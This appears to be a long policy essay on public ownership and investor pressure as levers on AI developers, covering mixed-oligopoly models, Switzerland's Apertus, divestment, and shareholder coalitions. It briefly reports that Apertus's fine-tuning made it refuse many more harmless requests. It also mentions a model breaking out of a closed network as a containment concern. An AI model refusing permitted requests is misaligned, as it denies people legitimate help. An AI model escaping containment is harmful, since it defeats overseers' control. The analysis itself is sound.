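Economists call a market with a few large sellers, at least one of them publicly owned, a mixed oligopoly. In the standard model, private firms maximise profit and the public firm maximises welfare, which is the value of the output to customers minus the cost of producing it. De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, found that with enough private rivals, welfare is higher if the public firm maximises profit too. Their 1986 working paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*,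 called this result "rather paradoxical".

An example with one public and three private firms shows how this can happen. The price is 42 minus total output, and producing *q* units costs *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. An AI developer might face costs like these if it had to rent scarce chips at ever higher prices.

| | Public firm maximises welfare | Public firm maximises profit |
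|---|---|---|
| Output of the public firm | 12 | 7 |
| Output of each private firm | 6 | 7 |
| Price | 12 | 14 |
| Value of total output to customers | 810 | 784 |
| Total cost of production | 126 | 98 |
| Welfare | 684 | 686 |

The welfare-maximising firm expands until its last unit costs 12, which is the most customers will pay for it. The private firms stop at 6 units each, where the last unit costs only 6, because selling more would push down their price. Too much of the output therefore comes from the firm where production is most expensive. The two extra units are worth 26 to customers but raise total costs by 28.

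With fewer private rivals, the benefit of the extra output outweighs the extra cost. With only one rival, welfare is 564 when the public firm maximises welfare and 551 when it maximises profit. Poyago-Theotoky explains in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* that privatisation never helps in this model if the public firm can commit to its output before the others choose theirs. In the example, it would commit to about 9 units, and welfare would rise to 689.

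The model leaves out safety, and including it could reverse the result. Suppose the public firm's units are harmless, while each private unit does some damage that the seller doesn't pay for. The private firms sell 18 units in total when the public firm maximises welfare and 21 when it does not. Avoiding those three units outweighs the welfare loss of 2 if each would do more than 0.67 of damage, about 5% of the price. A public developer that seems to produce too much may therefore be worth having if its rivals are careless.

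In another version of the model, a public competitor lowers the price only if its costs are low enough and its product is good enough. Poyago-Theotoky describes a market with one public and one private firm, where the public firm's cost per unit is higher by a fixed amount. If the price is 100 minus total output and the private firm produces at no cost, it charges 50 without a public rival. If the public firm's cost is 20, the price falls to 20, because the public firm sells at cost. If its cost is 40, the price falls only to 40, and at 50 or above the public firm sells nothing and the price stays at 50. A worse product has the same effect as a higher cost. If every customer values the public firm's model at 50 less than the private firm's, the public firm doesn't lower the price even if it also produces at no cost.

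Public ownership does not necessarily make a firm less efficient. According to Poyago-Theotoky, many studies have compared the efficiency of public and private firms, with mixed results.

### The AI public option

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier want governments to build their own models instead of taking shares in private companies. They worry that a government with shares in AI companies would protect those companies' profits. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they propose an "AI Public Option", named after the proposed government health plan that people could choose over private insurance. Public institutions would develop and run the models under democratic control, and private developers would have to match or beat this "competitive baseline" to win business.

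Their main example is Apertus, a language model from two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on up to 4,096 chips (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). At the end of that year, OpenAI was using more than 400 times as much computing power, though it used that power for much more than training one model.

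Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026 and can also work with images and audio. The team has published the model's weights, training data, code and methods, along with a charter of the values it should follow. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared the larger version with other models that anyone can download. The table gives scores in percent, with optional reasoning modes switched off. K2-V2 and OLMo 3.1 are fully open like Apertus, while Google's Gemma 4 is only open-weight.

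| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | K2-V2 (70 billion) | OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 74.5 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 31.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 69.8 | 71.2 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

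The science questions have four answer choices each, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus follows instructions well, but it trails Gemma 4 on every test here despite being more than twice the size. Gemma 4 is in turn behind the best closed models.

An earlier American proposal for public AI expected private contractors to offer better prices and deliver on time if they knew the government could build systems itself. Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, criticized the proposal in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), arguing that a government could not realistically compete with the largest AI companies. In his view, training a second set of frontier models would be too expensive, and the biggest hurdle would be hiring, because public employers rarely offer the pay or working culture that top researchers can get elsewhere.

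Imanol Schlag, one of the Apertus team's leaders, says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). Sanders and Schneier accept that it cannot seriously compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on performance.

Apertus has some users who value control over their data. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. But the Swiss web agency Liip put Apertus 1.5 in the open-source version of its chatbot about the city of Zurich and a cheap OpenAI model in the main version, according to its *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. If a Swiss agency that was keen to try Apertus still prefers OpenAI for its main service, OpenAI has little reason to change how it develops models.

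A public developer could catch up with private rivals faster by taking one over. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Sanders suggest turning both companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Investors have not done so, as Anthropic's stock-market debut showed. The proposal would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave. Many would probably join a private rival, and the public agency could soon fall behind.

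### What Apertus shows about the cost of openness

A public developer can be a useful yardstick even if it is a weak competitor. If a private developer claims that a safeguard would ruin its model, a public developer can test the safeguard and publish the results. The Apertus project did this with a training method that limits memorisation by leaving some words of each passage out of what the model learns to predict. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word copying, even of texts the model had seen 128 times, and that the model kept its performance on other tasks.

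The team also published scores after each stage of training. Between the first and last stages of fine-tuning the larger Apertus 1.5, its average across 37 tests rose from 52.2% to 61.2%, and its scores on tests for bias and toxic language improved. But Xu and colleagues also found that both sizes of the model became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A regulator could use these figures to ask another developer how often its model refuses harmless requests. The figures do not isolate the downsides of safety training, because the same stages also trained the model to converse better.

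It is harder to tell from the gap between Apertus and Gemma 4 how much openness lowers a model's scores. K2-V2 is fully open and the same size as Apertus, yet it scores 22 points higher in science, so publishing the training data cannot explain the whole gap. The rest could come from computing power, methods, or Apertus's unusually strict data selection, which excludes websites whose owners object to AI training, even if they objected only after the site was first copied.

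Apertus is a better yardstick for how much a developer can disclose. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026), an assessment by a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave the Swiss model's summary 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest among the summaries the lab first examined. But private developers can do just as well, since two small models from the French start-up Pleias have even better grades than Apertus in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

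The largest developers did not quickly follow this example. Three months after Apertus appeared, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. Many more developers published summaries around 2 August 2026, when the EU could start to enforce the rule. AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries by then and thought another 20 were missing. Most transparency grades were around C. The threat of fines probably persuaded more developers to publish than the Swiss example did. The example can still help regulators decide whether a vague summary is good enough, since the Apertus team produced a detailed one with far less money.

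Published rankings have had a mixed effect without a regulator behind them. Some companies may care about such comparisons, but the rankings did not stop others from falling behind. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Anthropic and AI21 Labs rose from the lower half in 2023 to the top two places in 2025, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two to the bottom two.

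### What a yardstick can reveal, and whom it cannot discipline

A public developer can show that a safety measure is possible, how long it takes, what it costs and what side effects it has. That evidence is most convincing when the public model can do the same dangerous things as the private ones. Apertus, for example, might never break out of a closed network simply because it is not good enough at hacking, in which case a regulator could learn nothing from its clean record about how to contain GPT-6 Astra.

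Apertus is also too small to show how the strictest rules work. By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger Apertus 1.5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for extra safety duties. Only a public developer close to the frontier could serve as a yardstick for those duties, such as a private laboratory that the public had bought control of. That developer would need far more money than Apertus, and its owner might be tempted to hide bad results that would lower the value of its shares.

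Comparison with a public developer, however accurate, puts pressure only on developers that have something to lose from it. A bank may drop a supplier whose models leak more data than the public developer's. But a criminal looking for help with a cyberattack will choose the model with the fewest safeguards, so an unfavourable comparison could attract such users. A foreign laboratory outside the regulator's reach, or one with no products yet, has little to lose from a bad result. The comparison also comes too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

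## Whether selling shares or setting conditions changes firms outside the owner's control

To put pressure on careless developers that can ignore an unfavourable comparison, a public owner could sell its shares in them or tell the other companies it owns not to buy from them. There is much more evidence on selling, because investors have used it for decades against apartheid, tobacco and pollution.

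### How selling shares could change a company

When an investor sells a share, another investor buys it, so the company neither gains nor loses money. The sale can affect the company financially only through the share price. If many investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price has to fall until others are willing to buy them. The company must then offer investors a higher return when it raises money, so its cost of capital goes up. If that cost rises from 9% to 11%, a project that earns 10% a year is no longer worth doing.

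New shareholders could also press the company to behave better. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, think this is unlikely, since an investor who sells over a company's conduct probably cares more about that conduct than the buyer does. A public owner that sold a controlling stake would reduce its coverage, and the buyer could drop any safety rules the public owner had imposed.

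Their model divides shares into clean and dirty ones. Some investors hold only clean shares, and everyone else will hold either kind if the return is good enough for the risk. The cost of capital of dirty firms, relative to clean ones, then rises by approximately

*M* × *V* × *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*M* is the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe assets, and *V* is the dirty firms' fraction of the stock market. *γ* is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse dirty shares. *ρ* is the correlation between clean and dirty returns, which equals 1 if they always move together.

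In slides on the work, Berk and van Binsbergen set *M* at 6%, *V* at 27%, *γ* at 2% and *ρ* at 0.93. With these values, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A developer that raised $50 billion would pay about $2.2 million more a year for it.

The effect is tiny partly because few investors refuse to hold the shares, and partly because clean and dirty shares are close substitutes. An investor who can swap clean shares for dirty ones with almost no change in risk will do so for a very small discount. Raising *γ* to 33%, the highest estimate they found, gives an effect of about 11 basis points. The formula gives a full percentage point only when *γ* is about 82%, which fits their conclusion that over 80% of investors would have to divest to have a significant effect.

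AI developers' share prices may move less closely with the rest of the market than polluters' do. But if AI developers made up 10% of the market and their correlation with the rest of it were only 0.6, divestment by investors with 2% of all wealth would still raise the developers' cost of capital by less than one basis point.

The formula is less reliable for an unlisted company like OpenAI, which raises money from a small number of large investors, so one investor's refusal could matter more. Berk and van Binsbergen would reply that other investors will fund any project that looks profitable. They think an investor does more good by funding useful projects that nobody else would. If a public owner sold $10 billion of AI shares, the sale would barely affect the developers' cost of capital, but the owner could spend the proceeds on safety research.

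### What happened to share prices

The campaign against apartheid is the classic test of divestment. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa by the end of the 1980s. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined whether the campaign had reduced the value of those companies. It included an event study, which looks for unusual price movements around particular dates. The event study covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

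They found little discernible effect on the companies, on banks with South African operations or on South Africa's own financial markets, and attributed this to how little of their business the companies did there. That explanation does not apply to an AI laboratory, whose whole business may be what the seller objects to. They also suggested that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries", which would be leakage in both ownership and activity. But share prices cannot show whether the campaign had a political effect on the South African government.

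Newer evidence also points to small effects on prices. Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies that entered or left a leading index of socially responsible American shares. Joining it raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, which was not statistically different from zero.

Other researchers have found much larger effects. Luo and Balvers (2014), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, explain the unusually high returns on "sin stocks" as compensation for the risk of a boycott. They describe a substantial financial impact that extends beyond the companies that funds avoid. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, cite a study of quarterly investor calls between 2016 and 2021. Managers of polluting firms thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean firms. On $50 billion of capital, that would be $1.3 billion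 a year, almost 600 times the figure from Berk and van Binsbergen's formula. But those managers may also have been reacting to the prospect of tougher climate laws, and their perceptions may have been wrong.

Chang and Hong (2026), in *Impact Trickles Down*, argue that studies of individual companies miss part of the effect. In their model, when harm grows with production, the most productive firms outbid others for investors and workers who care only about profit. Investors and workers who care about harm leave these firms, which carry on as before. Less productive firms change instead, presumably because they now have to reform to attract anyone. If this is right, selling shares in a leading laboratory might leave that laboratory unchanged but make some weaker ones more careful.

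Even the larger estimates are for pressure from many investors at once. A single public owner would probably hold too little of the market's wealth to noticeably raise a developer's cost of capital.

### Selling compared with voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them. In its model, a polluting firm does harm *h*, which it can avoid at a cost *d*. Investors give other people's welfare a weight *λ* between 0 (purely selfish) and 1. A sole owner pays the whole cost, so will clean up the firm only if *λh* is greater than *d*. An investor with a tiny part of many firms pays almost nothing, so will vote to clean up whenever *h* is greater than *d*, even if *λ* is very small.

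They illustrate this with DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incineration to avoid $350 million of harm from a toxic chemical. Incineration would have cost a shareholder with a 20% stake $3.8 million, so that shareholder would have voted for it only with a *λ* above about 0.01. At today's market values, it would cost an investor with a diversified $500,000 portfolio 19 cents.

Citizens who own an AI developer through a public fund are in much the same position as that small investor. In the earlier example of a $6 billion model, three months of testing cost the firm $3 billion. If the public owned half of the firm, it would lose less than $5 per American. Most citizens would probably accept that loss for a test that prevented a serious accident, but the fund's managers might not if ministers judged them by the dividend.

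Selling works less well in the model, because selfish investors buy more of the shares that others avoid. Unless the most concerned investors are willing to bear most of the cleanup cost themselves, nobody sells and no firm changes. Selling can even push firms into a cleanup that costs more than the harm it prevents. Investors who have forced a firm to change also gain by buying back into the firms that did not, which makes a promise to stay out hard to believe. A public fund that publishes its holdings, as Norway's does, can make that promise more believable.

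The result depends on votes binding the company and on most investors caring at least slightly about others. If most investors are purely selfish, Broccardo and colleagues find that selling is more effective than voting. They also think selling attracts more publicity, because newspapers can report each institution that divests. At Anthropic, where the founders and the trust choose the directors, a public owner with ordinary shares would lose little influence by selling them, and announcing the sale might achieve more than its votes had.

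A takeover can undo a shareholder vote for safety. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion if it skips a safety measure and $90 billion if it adopts it. After shareholders vote for the measure, a bidder offers $95 billion and threatens to pay less to anyone who holds out. Each small shareholder expects their own choice not to affect whether the bid succeeds, so they all sell. The bidder then drops the measure and gains $5 billion. In the United States, legal defences make such bids difficult if most shareholders object. A public owner with a majority could refuse to sell.

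### When dearer capital makes a firm more dangerous

If selling did raise the cost of capital, the company might become smaller but also dirtier. Hartzmark and Shue explain this with a formula for the value of a project:

value = first year's cash ÷ (cost of capital − yearly growth)

Suppose a careless project pays $6 billion in its first year and 2% more each year after that, while a careful one pays $3 billion in its first year and 5% more each year. If capital costs 8%, each is worth $100 billion. If it costs 9%, the careless project is worth about $86 billion and the careful one $75 billion, because a higher cost of capital reduces the value of distant income most.

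In the 2024 version of their paper, Hartzmark and Shue tested the idea on greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue from 2002 to 2020. The dirtiest fifth of firms emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the cleanest fifth. After a year in which a dirty firm's shares returned 10%, its emissions fell by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue, and they rose after bad years. The 8-ton change is more than a typical clean firm emits per million dollars of revenue, and clean firms' emissions hardly responded to returns.

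A share price might rise because investors expect a firm to become cleaner, so the paper repeated the test with the returns of other firms in the same industry and found a similar pattern. Three further tests tried to separate the cost of capital from ordinary changes in business and gave the same result. The 2026 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion.

However, they measured emissions per dollar, and they acknowledge that a large enough rise in the cost of capital also reduces a firm's total emissions. The same two effects would work against each other at an AI developer. If it did 10% less risky work but each unit became 12% more dangerous, total risk would rise by just under 1%.

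For a short safety test, the cost of capital matters much less than lost sales. Delaying the same income by three months reduces its value by about 2.4% if capital costs 10% a year and 3.4% if it costs 15%. The cost of capital would have a much larger effect on safety research whose benefits come only after several years. The greatest danger is probably a developer that is running out of money and has to release something quickly to survive.

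### Polluting plants that changed hands

A company can also sell the part of its business that attracts criticism. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied what happened to polluting plants after their owners sold them. They tracked the pollution using data from the US Environmental Protection Agency (Gies College of Business, 2025). Such a sale is close to leakage through ownership, because the plant stays the same while the pressure on its owner changes.

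Duchin and colleagues found that companies tended to sell polluting plants after environmental incidents put the companies under pressure. The buyers faced less pressure and had supply-chain relationships or joint ventures with the sellers. Pollution did not decline after the sales, either in total or adjusted for scale. If a sale moves a plant's emissions to a new owner without reducing them, the leakage rate is 100%.

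The sellers benefited anyway. Their environmental and social ratings rose, their regulatory compliance costs fell, and they talked more about sustainability in calls with investors. To check whether selling any factory has these effects, Duchin and colleagues also looked at sales of plants that did not pollute. Most of the findings did not appear in those sales, so environmental pressure is the more likely explanation.

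Comparing pollution before and after a sale may understate the harm. Suppose a plant emits 100 tons a year and public pressure would have forced its old owner to cut that to 70. If the new owner keeps emitting 100, the comparison shows no change, but the sale has prevented a cut of 30 tons. This loss is hard to measure because some plants might never have become cleaner under their old owners.

### Selling or spinning off a risky AI project

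An owned AI firm could do the same with a project that its public owner disliked. Suppose it is developing an agent that finds and exploits software weaknesses, and the project carries 10 units of risk a year. The owner's safety rules would reduce that to 4. The managers instead sell the project to a private start-up and sign a contract to use the finished agent.

| What the firm does | Risk at the owned firm | Risk at the buyer | Total |
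|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the project unchanged | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keeps it under the safety rules | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sells it to an equally careless buyer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sells it to a buyer half as careful | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Sells a copy and keeps its own under the rules | 4 | 10 | 14 |

An owner that looked only at its own firm would choose a sale, because a sale shows no risk there. The last row has no equivalent in the pollution study, because a company can sell a copy of a model's weights and keep using the original, which it cannot do with a factory. Buyers may also want the staff who built the project, and those people could continue the work even if the firm deleted the model.

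In a spin-off, the company puts the project into a new company and gives the shares to its existing shareholders. A public owner with 51% of the parent would therefore start with 51% of the new company, which would give it control if all shares had equal votes. The owner could easily lose that control later. If the new company issued 10% more shares to raise money and the owner bought none, the owner's stake would fall to 46%.

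The owner should therefore have its directors insist on approving any transfer of a powerful model, including licences and joint ventures. The directors could require the buyer to accept the same safety rules and outside audits, with a right to take the project back after a serious breach. A buyer would probably pay less on those terms. If the price fell from $3 billion to $2 billion, a public owner with 60% of the firm would bear $600 million of the reduction. If no buyer accepted the conditions, the owner could keep the project or close it.

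### Buying AI only from developers that meet a standard

A public owner can also use contracts to impose conditions on developers it has never owned. A fund that controls banks, hospitals and manufacturers could tell them all to buy AI only from developers that pass an agreed set of tests. Because the order would go to the customers, it could affect a foreign developer as easily as a domestic one. This approach puts pressure on developers through their sales, unlike conditions on cloud customers, which work through the services developers need to buy.

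Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year from its customers before fixed costs. The fund's companies provide a share *s* of that and will leave unless the developer meets the standard. The developer can replace a fraction *f* of the business it loses. Meeting the standard pays if

$20 billion × *s* × (1 − *f*) > yearly cost of the standard

The table shows the share of the developer's business that the fund's companies would need to provide, with invented costs.

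| What the standard requires | Yearly cost | Share needed if the developer replaces no lost business | Share needed if it replaces half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit and tests | $0.2 billion | 1% | 2% |
| Strong protection against theft | $1 billion | 5% | 10% |
| Delay that loses three months' profit | $5 billion | 25% | 50% |

A modest fund could therefore obtain an audit but is unlikely to obtain a long delay. Even the audit depends on the developer having trouble replacing the customers it would lose, and it may not. Suppose four developers each serve a quarter of the market and only one meets the standard. If the fund's companies make up 20% of demand, they can all move to that developer, and the customers they displace can move to the other three. Every developer then sells as much as before, so none has a reason to change. A second developer gains by meeting the standard only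 if the fund's companies need more than the first can supply.

Concentration among sellers can help if customers are hard to replace. Broccardo and colleagues argue that a single large employer may prefer to clean up rather than lose many of its potential workers. If enough people refuse to work for it, they can force the change without losing anything themselves. A dominant AI developer could likewise change its conduct rather than lose a large enough group of customers.

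A fund with 5% of every company owns 5% of the economy but may be unable to direct any of the companies' purchases. It needs enough votes to influence their boards, and other shareholders may object if approved models cost more. If the companies spent $10 billion a year on AI and approved models cost 5% more, they would pay an extra $500 million a year in total.

The fund's companies could ask their own suppliers to follow the same rule. If the companies made up 10% of a developer's business and their suppliers another 15%, the total of 25% would reach the threshold for the three-month delay, provided the developer could not replace any lost business. But a supplier could use an approved model for the fund's companies and a cheaper one for everyone else, and each extra contract in the chain would make this harder to detect. The rule would also put little pressure on a developer that gives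 its weights away, because that developer earns nothing from most users.

### What boycotts and supply contracts suggest

Consumer boycotts are a rough guide to how sellers respond when customers leave over their conduct. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of 90 boycotts, 24 of which at least partly achieved their aim. Another study found that sales of French wine fell by 26% in a boycott over France's opposition to the Iraq war, though other researchers dispute the effect. According to research that Broccardo and colleagues cite, boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the media, and much less by reducing its sales. A well-publicised standard might therefore influence a developer even if the fund's companies bought little from it.

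Large companies have an advantage over individual consumers because others can check whether they keep their word. In June 2020 Unilever said it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year because of hate speech and divisive content, and anyone could see whether its advertisements had disappeared. Outsiders would find it harder to check which AI model a bank uses, so the fund's companies would need to disclose their AI suppliers.

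Staff may have more power than customers over AI developers. Broccardo and colleagues expect a boycott by highly qualified workers to be more effective if a company cannot easily replace them. Few people can run a frontier training project, so if some of them refused to work for a careless developer, that could hurt it more than losing a few corporate customers. A public owner cannot organise that refusal by contract, but its own firm can offer those researchers jobs.

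The sales of the polluting plants are a reason for caution about relying on business relationships. The buyers often had supply-chain links with the sellers, who might have been able to demand cleaner production as a condition of trade, but pollution did not fall. The sellers may never have asked, since their ratings had already improved. A fund that wanted a different result from AI suppliers would have to write the standard into the contract, pay for independent tests, and have its companies stop buying from developers that failed them.

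## Investor coalitions and owners with holdings across the industry

A public owner rarely has enough votes at a bank or software company to decide which AI the company buys, but the owner could ask other shareholders for help. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and index funds (which hold shares in every company in a stock-market index) own large parts of these companies and of the listed AI developers. If these investors wanted safer AI for their own financial reasons, they could extend the owner's influence without a new law.

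### Why an investor in everything might want safety

A universal owner is an investor with holdings across so much of the economy that harm done by one company lowers the value of its others. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the standard example, with $2.1 trillion in about 7,000 companies, according to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). If an AI agent shut down a payments network, an investor who owned only the developer would bear only the developer's losses, while Norway's fund would also lose money on its shares in banks and shops. The fund therefore has a self-interested reason to want such harm prevented, unlike the investors in Broccardo and colleagues' model, who vote for a clean-up because they care a little about other people.

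In the earlier example of a three-month safety test, the developer gained only if the test removed at least a 30% chance of an accident. The threshold for society was 5%, because an accident would also do $50 billion of damage to others. If $20 billion of that damage fell on other companies, the threshold would be 10% for a fund with the same percentage stake in the developer and each of those companies. The fund would still ignore the $30 billion that fell on households and public bodies.

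Rosenbacke and colleagues extend the argument to companies that use AI. A faulty model can repeat a bad decision a million times before anyone notices, and a fund that holds shares in nearly every large company cannot hedge against that. They want funds to ask every company that develops or uses AI three questions: who can stop a system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. The funds would publish which companies had answered and vote their shares accordingly.

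### Why it might not act on that interest

Influence costs money, and the fund that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a campaign costs $5 million and saves companies a total of $1 billion in expected losses. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $10 million, so the campaign is worth paying for, though the fund would still prefer that another fund pay. A fund that owns 0.1% gains only $1 million, so it would do better to leave the campaign to others.

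Asset managers have even less reason to act, because they invest other people's money. If a manager's clients own 5% of every company, the campaign saves them $50 million. A manager that charges 0.1% a year would spend $5 million on the campaign to earn only an extra $50,000 a year. It may also lose clients in the meantime if its returns fall behind those of competitors that did not press for caution. Norway's fund can wait longer than most investors.

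The universal owner also gains from AI. Suppose other companies in the portfolio earn $2 billion a month more by using the new model. The three-month test then costs the fund's companies $9 billion in total instead of $3 billion. An accident on the first day would cost them $50 billion instead of $30 billion, because withdrawing the model would also wipe out ten months of those gains, or $20 billion. The fund therefore wants the test only if it removes at least an 18% chance of an accident (9 ÷ 50), up from 10% (3 ÷ 30). Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, once described companies that fail to adopt AI as "complete morons", according to Geo News. An owner that expects large gains across thousands of companies may press for faster releases.

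The argument is weakest for the worst harms, because a portfolio cannot lose more than its whole value. An investor who looks only at returns would lose the same amount in a disaster that destroyed the world economy as in one that killed everybody. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might be unable to insure against damage from a catastrophic AI incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic's shares still rose more than 34% on their first day of trading.

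### Shared owners and a softer race

According to the common-ownership hypothesis, investors who own shares in competing companies may prefer managers who compete less fiercely. If the same investors own two airlines, for example, a fare cut that takes passengers from one to the other gains them nothing. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared ownership had raised average US air fares by 3–7%.

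The result is disputed. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) studied the same industry and attributed the link between ownership and fares to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership. They found no sign that the shareholdings themselves had raised fares. It is also unclear how a fund that owns a few percent of an airline would influence the managers who set its fares, especially if the fund never discusses fares with them.

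If the effect exists, it could make an AI race safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. An investor with equal stakes in every team would not mind who won. With four teams that know nothing about capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's safety level from 0.25 to 0.5 and cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. Applying this result to shared ownership assumes that managers adopt their investors' view.

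The four-firm market shows why competition authorities would object. Suppose each manager values a dollar of a rival's profit at 20 cents. A firm then stops expanding when

price − unit cost = its own sales + 0.2 × its rivals' sales

Each firm sells about 18 units instead of 20, and total risk falls from 80 to 71, but the units are no safer. The gap between price and unit cost rises from 20 to 29, and customers pay higher prices for fewer units, which is what a cartel would want.

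Some investors already have stakes in several AI laboratories. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Competitors also own parts of one another. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and The Tech Portal reported that Microsoft and Alphabet joined four chip companies in a $26 billion private investment alongside Anthropic's stock-market listing. There is little sign so far that these shared holdings have weakened competition, since the laboratories kept releasing rival models within weeks of one another in 2026.

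### What happened to the climate coalitions

Investors have tried this kind of joint pressure on polluters. Climate Action 100+, which began in 2017, brought together hundreds of investors to press more than 150 large emitters to cut greenhouse gases. In February 2024 the asset-management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's fund, asked 59 companies to set targets for net zero emissions. Its *Responsible investment 2025* compares them with similar companies it had not approached. About ten of the 59 (17%) adopted science-based targets, a higher rate than in the comparison groups. The fund chose which companies to approach, so it may have picked ones that were readier to change, and a target is only a promise to cut emissions.

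In 2013, the Norwegian finance ministry asked the fund to talk with Shell about oil spills in the Niger Delta. The talks continued until Shell sold its onshore Nigerian business in March 2025. The fund then ended them, though the wells still existed under another owner. Similarly, if a coalition pressed an AI developer to drop a dangerous project, the developer could sell the project, which could then continue under another owner.

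#### The Texas case

In November 2024 eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output, which the states say raised prices. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. He ruled only that the accusation was plausible, and the states have not yet proved it at trial.

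The judge's reasoning in *Texas v. BlackRock* matters for any AI coalition because he treated ordinary conduct as possible evidence of an agreement. The investors had joined climate initiatives at around the same time, and the judge mentioned their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) adds that the states relied on the investors' meetings with managers and their similar votes on disclosure. Funds that joined an AI safety coalition in the same month and voted alike could face the same claim.

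Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it will not ask a company to reduce its carbon emissions or threaten to sell shares to influence a company's actions. BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March they asked the judge to narrow it, arguing that claims based on electricity buyers are too far removed from coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed this request in April, the latest step on the docket.

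A request for better protection against model theft should be fairly safe under the states' theory because it does not reduce what a developer sells. A joint request to slow training is close to what the states allege about coal. US antitrust law does not apply to the federal government, so if a federal owner joined such a request, its private partners would bear most of the legal risk. The Sanders bill would also ban its own commission from coordinating competitors.

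### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholder proposals about AI received low support at several companies in 2025 and 2026. Average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). An AI proposal at IBM received 2.4%, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

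These figures understate support among other investors, because founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. The last column of the table estimates support among everyone else, assuming that the founders voted against and that every share was voted.

| Proposal | Company | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 | Estimated support without founders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% | – |
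| Same | Alphabet | – | 7.4% | 16% |
| Same | Meta | – | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on risks from the data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% | 26% |
| Same | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% | 26% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | – | 3.7% | 8% |
| One vote for every share | Alphabet | – | 31.2% | 66% |
| Same | Meta | – | 26.5% | 68% |

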